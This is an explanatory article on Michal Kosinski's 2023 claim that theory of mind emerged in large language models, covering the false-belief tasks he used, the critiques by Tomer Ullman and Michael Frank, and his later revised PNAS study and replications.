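# Michal Kosinski's influence on machine psychology and the psychological testing of AI

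## Theory-of-mind tests and Kosinski's February 2023 study

Researchers in machine psychology study artificial intelligence (AI) models by giving them experiments and tests that psychologists designed for people. They mainly study large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next word in text, such as those behind ChatGPT. The practice took shape in 2022 and 2023, and a study by Michal Kosinski helped draw attention to it. He reported in February 2023 that the newest LLMs passed tests psychologists use to judge whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs.

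Kosinski is a psychometrician, a specialist in measuring mental traits and abilities. He says that at Cambridge, where he earned his doctorate, he pioneered ways to predict people's psychological traits from their digital footprints. He did his early work on language models at Stanford's business school and has since become a professor at the University of Hong Kong, according to the London Speaker Bureau, which represents him.

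### False-belief tasks

Theory of mind is the ability to track what others know, believe, want or intend. Research on it goes back to the late 1970s, when the American psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff devised experiments to find out whether a chimpanzee could infer what someone else was thinking (Discover Magazine, *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind*, 2023). In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner developed the false-belief task, in which a child hears a short story about a character who believes something the child knows to be untrue, and then has to say what the character thinks or will do. The task is a good test of theory of mind because a child who simply reports the facts, without considering what the character knows, will give the wrong answer.

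Kosinski used two kinds of theory-of-mind test. In one, the unexpected contents task, a container's label does not match what is inside. In his main example, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. Anyone who can distinguish Sam's belief from the facts will predict that she expects chocolate.

In an unexpected transfer task, an object moves while the character is away. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark takes the cat out, puts it in a box and leaves for work. When John comes home he should look in the basket, although the reader knows that the cat is in the box.

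Psychologists usually present such stories to children using toys, drawings or puppets. The stories also work as plain text, so a researcher can give one to an LLM as a prompt, the text that a model continues or answers.

### Psychological tests of language models before Kosinski's preprint

Other researchers had already given psychological tests to language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated OpenAI's GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment. Their article came out on 2 February 2023, two days before Kosinski's preprint, but the work dates from 2022. They gave GPT-3 twelve well-known problems on judgement and reasoning, and every answer was either correct or a mistake that people often make. Small changes in wording made its answers less like people's. In one classic puzzle, the solver must choose which of four cards to turn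 over to check a rule. GPT-3 chose the right pair, but chose a wrong pair when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order. Because the training text had probably included the famous problems, Binz and Schulz also generated new tasks by computer. GPT-3 did better than people at a repeated choice between two options with uncertain payoffs, but failed badly at causal reasoning.

Two teams had already tested theory of mind specifically. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on two existing question sets. On SocialIQa, which covers people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, it scored 55%, more than 30 points below people. On ToMi, which uses computer-generated stories much like the one about the cat, it correctly answered 90 to 100% of the questions about where an object was or had been. It never scored above 60% on questions about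 where a character thought the object was, even though there were only two possible answers. Sap and colleagues doubted that simply building larger models was the best way to close the gap.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a more favourable result in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* They wrote 12 new transfer stories in 192 versions. In half of the versions, the character watches the object move, so the character's belief should be correct. This true-belief control exposes a model that names the old location regardless of what the character saw. GPT-3 favoured the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people who had passed an attention check. Trott and colleagues concluded that some of the human ability could come from exposure to language alone, but that people must also draw on something else, because the model's probabilities did not fully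 account for the human answers.

Trott and colleagues may have found a higher score partly because they tested davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, while Sap and colleagues relied mainly on the original. ToMi is also harder, with irrelevant events in the stories and questions about what one character thinks another character thinks.

By December 2022, Kosinski was also testing language models for errors of reasoning. *Machine intuition* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested GPT-3.5, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had released the month before, on 150 variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker therefore costs $80, but GPT-3.5 subtracted 40 from 200 and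 answered $160. It gave the tempting wrong answer in 86.7% of these problems. It also accepted the false premise in 72% of 50 questions such as which museum shows Michelangelo's *Mona Lisa*.

By the time the study reached a journal, its finding was out of date. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) reported in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4 answered 96% of the reflection problems correctly. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis had written the new problems so that the model could not have memorised them, and Kosinski did the same in his next study.

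### The February 2023 preprint

Kosinski posted that study online on 4 February 2023, before peer review, under the title *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. By August he had softened "May" in the title to "Might".

Kosinski hypothesized that theory of mind could emerge in an AI system without anyone building it in on purpose. Human writing is full of people who hold different beliefs, and a model would predict such writing better if it could keep track of who believes what. As precedents, he cited image-processing networks that had learned to count without anyone intending it, and language models that had picked up arithmetic and translation. He also cited evidence that theory of mind and language develop together in people, including the late appearance of theory of mind in people who have had very little exposure to language.

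The assistants wrote 20 contents stories and 20 transfer stories. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Kosinski could write each question as an unfinished sentence and check the probabilities of the two candidate endings. He gave the models no worked examples and reset them after each answer.

The bag story had three such sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can see what it is full of, which only checks whether the model has the contents right. GPT-3.5 completed it with "popcorn" with 100% probability. In the second, she believes that the bag is full of something, and "chocolate" got 99%. Kosinski worried that the verb alone might signal the answer, because writers have little reason to mention that a person believes something unless the belief is odd or mistaken. He therefore left the verb out of the third sentence, in which Sam is delighted to have found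 the bag because she loves eating a certain food. "Chocolate" still led "popcorn" by 82% to 14%.

The precaution was sensible, because Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3 leaned towards the book's old location after the words "Sean thinks the book is in the", but towards its true location when the text said only that Sean goes to get the book. In the cat story the verb made no difference, and GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

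Kosinski also ran each of the 40 tasks in reverse, for example with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn" or with the cat ending up in the basket. He counted a task as solved only if the model answered all three questions correctly in both versions. A model choosing at random between the two candidate words would have a 1 in 64 chance of answering all six correctly.

That rule makes it hard to pass by guessing, but it is less effective against a model that answers by fixed habit. The character is mistaken in both versions of every story, so a model could get full marks on the belief questions without tracking any beliefs, by always answering with the word on the label or the place where the character left the object. Trott and colleagues had covered this possibility by including true-belief stories, but Kosinski's 40 tasks had none.

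Kosinski fed the two example stories to GPT-3.5 one sentence at a time and recorded how the probabilities changed. After the opening sentence, which mentions only a bag filled with popcorn, "popcorn" was the more likely ending to the sentence about what Sam loves eating. Once the story had mentioned the label and said that Sam had never seen the bag, "popcorn" and "chocolate" were each about 50% likely. "Chocolate" rose to about 80% when the story added that she could not see inside. When Kosinski added an ending in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, "chocolate" fell back to almost zero.

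Kosinski added two moves to the cat story that happen while John is in the room. The model's probability that John would look in the basket was 80% after he put the cat there, fell to 10% when Mark moved it in front of him, and rose again when John put it back. When Mark moved the cat a second time, while John was away, the basket remained the likely answer. A model that just named the last place John put the cat would not have produced the fall to 10%. This is the best evidence in the preprint that the answers depended on what the character could see, though it rests on two stories and a single model.

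Each story already mentioned the two key words equally often, but Kosinski also tested whether the words alone, regardless of order, could lead GPT-3.5 to the right answers. He randomly shuffled the words of the two example stories, 10,000 times each, and followed each jumbled version with the three intact questions. GPT-3.5 answered all three correctly for 3% of the jumbled bag stories and 11% of the jumbled cat stories. Random choice between the two words would give 12.5%, so the mix of words in a story was not enough to produce the right answers. However, shuffling destroys all of a story's grammar and sequence at once, so this check does not show whether the model followed the character's belief or used some simpler pattern in how such stories usually run.

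Kosinski ran the 40 tasks on nine models. Eight came from OpenAI, and the ninth was Bloom, an open-access model about as large as GPT-3.

| Model | Released | Tasks solved | Kosinski's comparison with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models | from 2018 | almost none | none |
| First large GPT-3 (davinci-001) | 2020 | about 30% | below five-year-olds, who score 43% |
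| Bloom | July 2022 | about 30% | below five-year-olds |
| davinci-002 | January 2022 | 70% | seven-year-olds |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | November 2022 | about 92% | nine-year-olds |

GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks. Stronger commercial models have since reached or passed the human average on standardised theory-of-mind tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025).

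The ages in the last column are the weakest part of the result. Kosinski took the children's scores from an earlier study in which other psychologists had used their own tasks. He argued that his format was, if anything, harder, since the models had no puppets to look at, had to solve each story in several variants and had to supply a word where children often need only say yes or no. But the match between scores and ages was loose. In a revision the next month, Kosinski matched davinci-002's unchanged score of 70% to six-year-olds and GPT-3.5's score, now 90%, to seven-year-olds.

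The word "spontaneously" is also questionable. The jump from 30% to 70% happened between two versions of GPT-3 of roughly the same size, so size cannot explain it, but their training differed. OpenAI had tuned davinci-002 to follow instructions, and for GPT-3.5 it had also used human feedback on the model's answers, as Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski had noted in December. Trott and colleagues excluded models trained with that kind of feedback from their study, reasoning that such models no longer learn purely from the statistics of language. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on false-belief tasks in particular, and Kosinski was right that nobody had shown how to engineer the ability. But his explanation, that it was a by-product of better language skills, was a guess, because OpenAI had not published the details of the training.

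### The dilemma and the call for a psychology of AI

Kosinski offered two interpretations of the result. GPT-3.5 might have solved the tasks without any theory of mind, by using regularities in language that nobody had noticed, including the psychologists who wrote the tests. He argued that this would cast doubt on the tests and on decades of research that depended on them, because people might be using the same regularities. Alternatively, something like theory of mind might be emerging in language models as they got better at language. Kosinski left both possibilities open in the preprint's discussion, but its title and abstract favour the second.

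Trott and colleagues described much the same choice. They wrote that success by GPT-3 could support the claim that LLMs represent beliefs, or it could be evidence that the false-belief task is not a valid measure of that ability. Kosinski put the choice more sharply, arguing that sceptics who deny LLMs the ability would have to reject the task's validity.

Kosinski's argument assumes, without defending the premise, that a shortcut available to GPT-3.5 is also available to a child. GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words, far more than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime, and these may well have included published false-belief stories. The same task could therefore measure belief-tracking in a five-year-old and something much shallower in a language model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Tomer Ullman soon gave the shallower reading some support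 with altered stories, including one with a transparent bag, that GPT-3.5 often got wrong. Kosinski's own stricter test later produced lower scores.

At the end of the preprint, Kosinski wrote that AI models had become too complex for anyone to work out their abilities from their design. Psychologists and neuroscientists had long faced the same problem with "the original black box: the human brain", and he hoped that psychological science would help people keep up with AI as it changed. He also thought research on neural networks could teach psychologists something about the brain. Brains and networks might have arrived at similar ways of working out what others think, just as insects, birds and mammals evolved wings separately because they faced the same problem of flight.

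Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski had already recommended methods from cognitive science for studying opaque AI models two months earlier, and Binz and Schulz had just justified their experiments by pointing to psychologists' experience with "another notoriously impenetrable algorithm: the human mind". Kosinski's study made a similar case, but with a finding simple enough for a headline. Discover Magazine reported on 17 February that GPT-3 performed at the level of a nine-year-old, and ended with his view that psychologists would play an important part in studying AI.

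In March, Kosinski's co-author Hagendorff (2023) named the field in *Machine Psychology*. The paper gathered the existing studies, all from 2022 or later, and listed Kosinski's as one of six on theory of mind. Its table of the branches of psychology that researchers could apply to LLMs uses Kosinski's study as the example for developmental psychology.

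## The objections of Ullman and Frank and the standards they proposed

Kosinski had made his stories and methods public, so other researchers could rerun the test. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, did so before the end of February 2023 and reported the results in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He rewrote two of Kosinski's 40 stories, the popcorn bag and the cat in the basket, in four ways each. He gave the eight variants to GPT-3.5, the model with the best score, and measured the probabilities of the possible endings as Kosinski had. In all but one variant, the character has good reason to believe the truth, so the original story's correct answer is now wrong.

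### Eight variants of two stories

In one variant, the popcorn is in a transparent plastic bag. The bag is still labeled "chocolate" and Sam reads the label, but she can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 nevertheless completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving it a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

The model did better on the sentence in which Sam is delighted with her find and loves eating a certain food, where "popcorn" led by 58% to 36%. That sentence leaves out the verb "believes", so a hint from the verb may explain part of the failure.

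Ullman at first reported that GPT-3.5 got both sentences wrong. In a correction, he attributed the second error to a double space he had mistakenly typed before "Sam finds the bag", which put "chocolate" ahead at 53%. Few human readers would notice the extra space. The correction removed one of Ullman's results, but it also illustrates his complaint that irrelevant changes can flip the model's answers. This sensitivity is a problem for anyone who relies on a single wording, including Ullman.

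The variant about Mark has the same events as the original, except that both men come back at the end and the question is about Mark, who put the cat in the box himself. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket as the place where Mark thinks the cat is. For where he will look, it gave 54% to the basket and 43% to the box. Ullman suspected that the model's training data included many published false-belief stories, and that it had learned from them that people look where the object isn't.

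The wording is a little unfair, though. Kosinski ended his story by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, and Ullman made that sentence plural to cover both men. The plural sentence is true of Mark only because nothing happened after he left, but it suggests that he missed something.

In the other six variants, GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer every time:

| Story | Ullman's change | Wrong answer | Probability after "believes" or "thinks" | Probability after the other sentence |
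|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| Bag | A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes it | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Cat | The containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | chest | 94% | 90% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | basket | 97% | 74% |
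| Cat | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% | 94% |

Across both sentences in all eight variants, GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer 15 times out of 16. Some of these failures are more informative than others. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to expect popcorn either, but the unfinished sentence requires the model to give her a belief. Ullman asked only that the model not settle on chocolate. The story with the phone call still says that John doesn't know what happened in his absence, which seems inconsistent with Mark having told him. The wrong answer about a woman who filled and labelled the bag herself is harder to excuse. GPT-3.5 also kept making mistakes about the transparent containers when Ullman had John look carefully around the room, and it made similar errors with opaque containers when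 the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

### Ullman's rules for judging models

Ullman concluded that theory of mind had probably not emerged in LLMs. He thought it quite possible that later models would pass both the classic tests and his variants, so he argued for ways of judging such results that would also apply to models after GPT-3.5.

Ullman wrote that researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind. People readily see faces in clouds and ascribe intentions to the wind or to germs, and they are likely to make the same mistake with a machine that writes well. But he believed that a computer could in principle reproduce any human mental ability, and he suggested combining LLMs with existing programs that model how people reason about one another.

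This is ordinary scientific caution about who has to supply the evidence, but it is less useful for interpreting a failure. Ullman said "the simplest answer" was that the models had not yet learned anything like theory of mind, though he allowed that they might have made the mistake about the cat on the basket because they poorly understood the scene, or words like "on" and "in".

Developmental psychologists call such side difficulties task demands, and know that they can make a child fail at something the child can do. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same problem in LLMs by testing the same knowledge in an easier and a harder way. On the reflection problems that Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski had written, for instance, a model either had to produce the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability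 than the tempting wrong one. Models scored lower with the harder method, and the gap was widest for those that were smaller or had less training. Ullman had used the easier method, comparing probabilities, so the format of his questions probably did not cause the failures he found, though the content of his stories might have.

His second rule was that a revealing failure should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It has scored over 99%, but it has probably memorised the small products, because a general method of multiplying would work on larger numbers too. Ullman argued that, in the same way, 20 solved stories do not outweigh one failure that suggests the model was never tracking beliefs.

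The analogy works only if nothing else explains the failure. Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they lose track of the digits. Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble a person, but did not test any people. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) noted that another team had since tested people on such altered stories and found that they too did worse than on the originals, though still significantly better than LLMs.

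Hu and colleagues also pointed out that putting a story into words changes it. In a puppet show, a label is just part of the scene, but when a writer mentions a label, readers look for a reason. If a story says that Sam reads the label on a bag she can see through, a reader may well assume that the label matters. A failure on an altered story is therefore as strong as evidence as Ullman took it to be only when people pass the same story easily and its other demands are small. The story about Mark comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it requires no more physical reasoning than the original.

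Ullman's third rule was to judge an answer partly by the process that produced it. The rule let him avoid Kosinski's dilemma, in which either LLMs have theory of mind or the tests for it are faulty. His example was a motion detector wired to a recording that tells people to have a nice day. Ignoring the recording is not rude, though ignoring a person who meant the same words would be. Likewise, a false-belief task can be a good test for children and still leave doubt about whether a machine that passes it has theory of mind, because children take in vastly less language than an LLM and probably have minds of a different structure.

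Hu and colleagues illustrated the point with a hypothetical robot that takes the mirror test. A child or animal with a red dot on its forehead passes this test by reaching for its own forehead, which shows that it recognises its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would have to conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

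This defeats the dilemma, because a child need not share the model's shortcut. *Understanding Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, still cites Ullman's variants as a reason to doubt that tests valid for people can settle the question for LLMs. But the rule is hard to apply, and Ullman conceded that it was difficult to know what was happening inside such models.

Psychologists don't agree on how people work out what others are thinking. According to Hu and colleagues, people might reason backwards from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a mental state. Until psychologists agree, a sceptic can always say that a model reached its answer in the wrong way. Hu and colleagues suggested checking whether an ability carries over to a new kind of situation. In the AGENT test set, for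 example, a model can learn from scenes where a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then be tested on scenes where the shortcut is a hole in a barrier.

Ullman anticipated the complaint that he had offered neither a systematic set of test items nor a way to generate them. He wrote that he could have done so by varying what characters can see, what they hear from people they trust, and whose beliefs the question is about. He held back because developers could then train a model on the items until it passed, and nobody would know what it had learned. He apologised in a footnote because his own paper was probably already causing that problem.

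Hu and colleagues later called this "training away", and compared it to correcting a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time the machine gets a product wrong, someone adds the right answer. It makes fewer mistakes but never learns to multiply. The worry is reasonable, but Ullman's solution left other researchers without a shared set of items. They could not easily measure how often his alterations caused failures, and a sceptic could attribute any later success to training.

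### Frank's criteria

In April 2023 Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, asked on Twitter what it means for an LLM to "have" an ability. He wrote that developmental psychologists had argued about the same question for decades when studying children, and had some ground rules. His thread is about a whole genre of studies and does not name Kosinski, but its criteria apply directly to the February test.

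Frank asked for dozens of test items, because a handful of stories may share some quirk. He also asked for many generated answers to each item, because an LLM can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Kosinski's 40 stories meet the first demand. Kosinski had less need to collect repeated answers, because the probability of a word shows how often the model would produce it if sampled many times.

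Researchers should also try a range of prompts, since a child may fail one version of a question and pass another. Kosinski had varied the sentences at the end of each story, but only within one format. Ullman showed that even a double space can change a result.

Frank's third criterion was an argued link between the measure and the ability. Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is meant to. Kosinski had relied on the false-belief task's standing in research on children. Psychologists have argued for decades about what the task reveals in children, and that work does not automatically transfer to machines. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* in 2023, saying that tests of human psychology depend on many assumptions that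 may not hold for LLMs.

Frank also asked for a control condition, a task that matches the test in everything except the ability being tested. His example was the false-photograph task. Someone photographs an object, the object then moves, and the child has to say where the object is in the picture. Like a false belief, the photograph is out of date, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's mind. A child who passes the photograph task but fails the belief task has trouble with beliefs specifically. If an LLM passes both equally well, it may just be good at keeping track of outdated information.

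Kosinski's February test had no control of this kind and no true-belief stories. In an example from *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023), Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly predicted where Natalie would look if she had been out of the room during the move, but got the easier true-belief version wrong, in which she never leaves. Kosinski added true-belief controls when he later rewrote his test.

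Frank then added that test items should be new, so that they cannot have appeared in a model's training data, and that researchers should vary the model's settings, such as the one that controls how randomly it chooses words. Kosinski's stories were new, although they followed a familiar plot. Four days after the thread appeared, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik endorsed it, writing "Absolutely right and we're on it!"

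Frank developed these ideas in two commentaries that year. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, he compared studying an LLM to first meeting an alien intelligence. Scientists would want to know whether the aliens understood other minds or could reason about cause and effect, and developmental psychologists already ask such questions about children. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell set out six principles of her own in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. She credits Frank with the keynote's framing in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

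In *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, Frank (2023) proposed that LLMs could help scientists study how language and reasoning emerge, provided that the models were open. Kosinski's high scores all came from OpenAI's closed models, which did not meet this condition.

A company can change a closed model or withdraw it. When Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) wanted to run some follow-up tests for *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using was no longer available. Researchers who control the training can also do experiments that are impossible with a finished model. Hu and colleagues credit Frank with the idea of training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and comparing how well they do on theory-of-mind tasks. This would directly test Kosinski's explanation that the ability is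 a by-product of learning language.

### A few counterexamples or dozens of items

By Ullman's rule, the answer about Mark is enough to cast serious doubt on the claim that GPT-3.5 reasons about beliefs, but it falls well short of what Frank asked for. Ullman altered two stories, tested one model and wrote every variant himself. He also tried other alterations that he did not report in full, so readers cannot tell from his paper how many of them GPT-3.5 handled correctly.

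The two standards suit different claims. A counterexample can undermine the claim that a model has a general method for working out what people believe, but it cannot test claims about how often the model goes wrong or whether one model is better than another. Kosinski made claims of this second kind when he scored models and compared them with children.

To reveal the problem Ullman found, Kosinski also needed true-belief controls, which is in effect what most of Ullman's variants are. Another 400 stories with the same design as Kosinski's would not have shown how GPT-3.5 handles a character whose belief is correct.

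Shapira and colleagues came closer to satisfying both critics by applying Ullman's alterations to the rest of Kosinski's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the transparent-container stories correctly, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Pi and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, collected 20 answers per story and found that both models were right about 20% of the time. So the models' failure on Ullman's transparent bag story was not a one-off, although GPT-4 reached about 90% when the story stated that the character recognised what was inside.

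By 2025 Ullman was asking for much of what Frank had wanted. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, still regard altered stories as a step in the right direction, but they recommend that researchers state the extra demands of each test, add control conditions for those demands and measure how people do on the same items. They also suggest using open models that don't change, and cite Frank for the idea.

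## How Kosinski changed the test and answered his critics

Kosinski posted seven versions of his study online between February 2023 and November 2024. In March 2023 he added GPT-4, which solved 95% of the original tasks. In the version of 29 August, he added a set of true-belief controls to every false-belief story, and GPT-3.5's score fell sharply. Scores fell again by the final version, presumably because he had adjusted the stories on reviewers' advice. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study on 29 October 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*.

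| Version | GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | about 92%, nine-year-olds | not tested |
| March 2023 | 90%, seven-year-olds | 95% |
| August 2023 | 35%, three-year-olds | 90%, seven-year-olds |
| PNAS, October 2024 | 20%, below three-year-olds | 75%, six-year-olds |

The new title no longer states a finding, but Kosinski kept the hypothesis. He suggested in the August preprint's abstract that theory of mind (ToM) "may have spontaneously emerged" in LLMs, and in the PNAS abstract that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged as an unintended by-product of better language skills.

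Kosinski credited reviewers and critics such as Ullman for the changes to the test. The new design also meets some of the demands Frank made in April 2023, but there is no evidence that Frank prompted it. The February 2024 version cites 73 works, none of them by Frank.

### Eight stories and 16 questions

In the revised bag story, Sam finds the bag and reads the label but doesn't open the bag or look inside. The model completes two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and can clearly see what it is full of, which checks that the model has the contents right. In the other, she calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something. This second sentence replaces one that used the word "believes", which Kosinski had suspected of hinting at the answer.

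He also removed a hint from the cat story, the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. John and Mark now close the basket and the box, so John can't glimpse the cat.

Each story has three controls, in which a small change should make the character's belief correct. In the bag story, the label is right, Sam looks inside, or a friend tells her what the bag holds. In the cat story, John is in the room when Mark moves the cat, Mark phones to tell him about the move, or Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket. Ullman had used versions of the phone call and of the friend telling Sam, and GPT-3.5 had failed both.

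Kosinski then reversed all four stories by swapping popcorn with chocolate, or the basket with the box. A task therefore has eight stories with two questions each, and a model solves it only if it gets all 16 answers right.

Suppose a model always answers that Sam believes the label. It will be right in the false-belief story, where the label is her only information, and in the story where the label is correct. It will be wrong when she has looked inside or heard from someone else. The same happens in the reversed stories. Even if the model gets every question about the actual contents right, it scores 12 out of 16 and gets no credit for the task, whereas in February it would have got full marks. A model that always answers with the actual contents scores 14 but also fails, because it gets Sam's false belief wrong in both versions of the story.

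### What happened to the scores

GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the original tasks but only 60% of the rewritten ones, even before Kosinski added the controls. A third of its successes therefore seem to have depended on the stories' wording. With the controls, its score dropped to 20%, so it got at least one control wrong in two-thirds of the tasks where it had handled the false belief correctly. Kosinski's own data largely support Ullman's suspicion about this model.

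GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski took as confirmation that its answers were robust. It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the 95% came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the 75% from the June version. The 75% is also less precise than Kosinski reported. He gave a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 84%, but the usual formula gives about 62% to 88% for 40 pass-or-fail tasks. His interval fits 80 results, as if each task had been counted twice.

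The controls also cover only three ways of making a belief true, and none involves a transparent container or an object in plain view. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites a test by Shapira and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when the object was on a box instead of in it. GPT-4's score of 75% on Kosinski's test is good evidence that it wasn't simply assuming that characters are always mistaken, but weaker evidence that it could work out what people know in situations he had not included.

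For the final comparison with children, Kosinski used averages from a meta-analysis of 178 studies instead of a single earlier study. This is a firmer basis, but the children and the models still took different tests. He noted that his scoring was stricter than is usual with children, who don't have to get 16 answers right to pass. He also cited research showing that children between four and six make mistakes on true-belief stories. Under his rules, six-year-olds might well score below the average he used for them, which would mean he underrated GPT-4, but finding out would require giving children the same stories.

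*Making sense of transformer success*, published in 2025, still gives the older age estimates found in the August 2023 preprint, which put GPT-3.5 at the level of a three-year-old and GPT-4 at that of a seven-year-old.

### Does one ability explain both kinds of task?

Across the 11 models in the revised study, scores on the contents tasks and the transfer tasks correlated at .98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kosinski inferred that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives performance on both.

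The correlation is not enough to support that. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. The models Kosinski tested likewise range from GPT-1, with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to versions of GPT-3 with about 175 billion and GPT-4, whose size is unknown. Any two skills that improve as models get larger and newer would be closely correlated in this group, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

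Eight of the 11 models also solved 5% of the tasks or fewer, so the figure depends mostly on GPT-4 and the two versions of GPT-3.5. GPT-4's scores on the two types of task were 30 points apart. A single ability could produce that gap if the transfer tasks are harder, but the gap is little evidence of one.

Trott and colleagues have since extended their study to 41 models that anyone can download. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that larger models were more sensitive to what a character knows, so size is a confounder. A fairer test of Kosinski's inference would compare many models of similar size. It would also include a task that doesn't involve beliefs, such as Frank's false-photograph task, to see whether scores on the two false-belief tasks correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on that task.

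### Kosinski's replies to Ullman

Kosinski argued that researchers should interpret a model's failures as rigorously as its successes. He objected that Ullman's few examples could not establish how often GPT-3.5 fails. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a failure rate from Ullman's paper, but it doesn't answer his argument that one revealing failure can be enough to show that a model lacks a general method. By the time PNAS published Kosinski's study, Shapira and colleagues had also found a high failure rate for the transparent containers, and he cites their paper.

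He also argued that no experiment can prove that LLMs lack theory of mind, just as seeing only white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones. Strictly speaking, that's true, but if the older models' scores of zero were no evidence that they lacked the ability, he would have no grounds for suggesting that it emerged in later ones.

Kosinski's most specific reply was that GPT-3.5 might have failed the stories with transparent containers because it did not understand transparency. He compared this to an intelligence test that underprivileged children failed because one item required knowing what a regatta is.

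Pi and colleagues tested this explanation with a technique they call SCALPEL, in which researchers add one missing inference at a time to a story that a model gets wrong. They used 14 stories that Shapira and colleagues had adapted from Kosinski's. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. With two options, guessing would give 50%. The models chose correctly this often:

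| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the container is "transparent") | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
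| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Telling the models that anyone can see inside a transparent container made no difference, although it should have helped if they had merely misunderstood the word "transparent". Mentioning that Anna looks at the container did help, but the models improved greatly only when the story said that she recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues added the last two versions as controls, to check that GPT-4 wasn't just benefiting from a longer story or from a reference to Anna's mind. Both helped somewhat, but far less than saying that she recognised the contents.

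These results count against Kosinski's specific explanation, though Pi and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-3.5 than Ullman did. They are more consistent with his general point that a model can fail because it lacks some other piece of knowledge. *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly argues that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag and so has more trouble inferring that a person would see what is in one.

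But Pi and colleagues point out that this inference, that someone who looks at a thing will usually know what it is, may be a crucial part of understanding other minds. If so, the models lacked some of the ability that the test is meant to measure. Pi and colleagues concluded that the models were doing more than matching patterns, but that their grasp of other minds was less robust than people's. According to Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, people don't find the item easy either, so it is a poor basis for a verdict.

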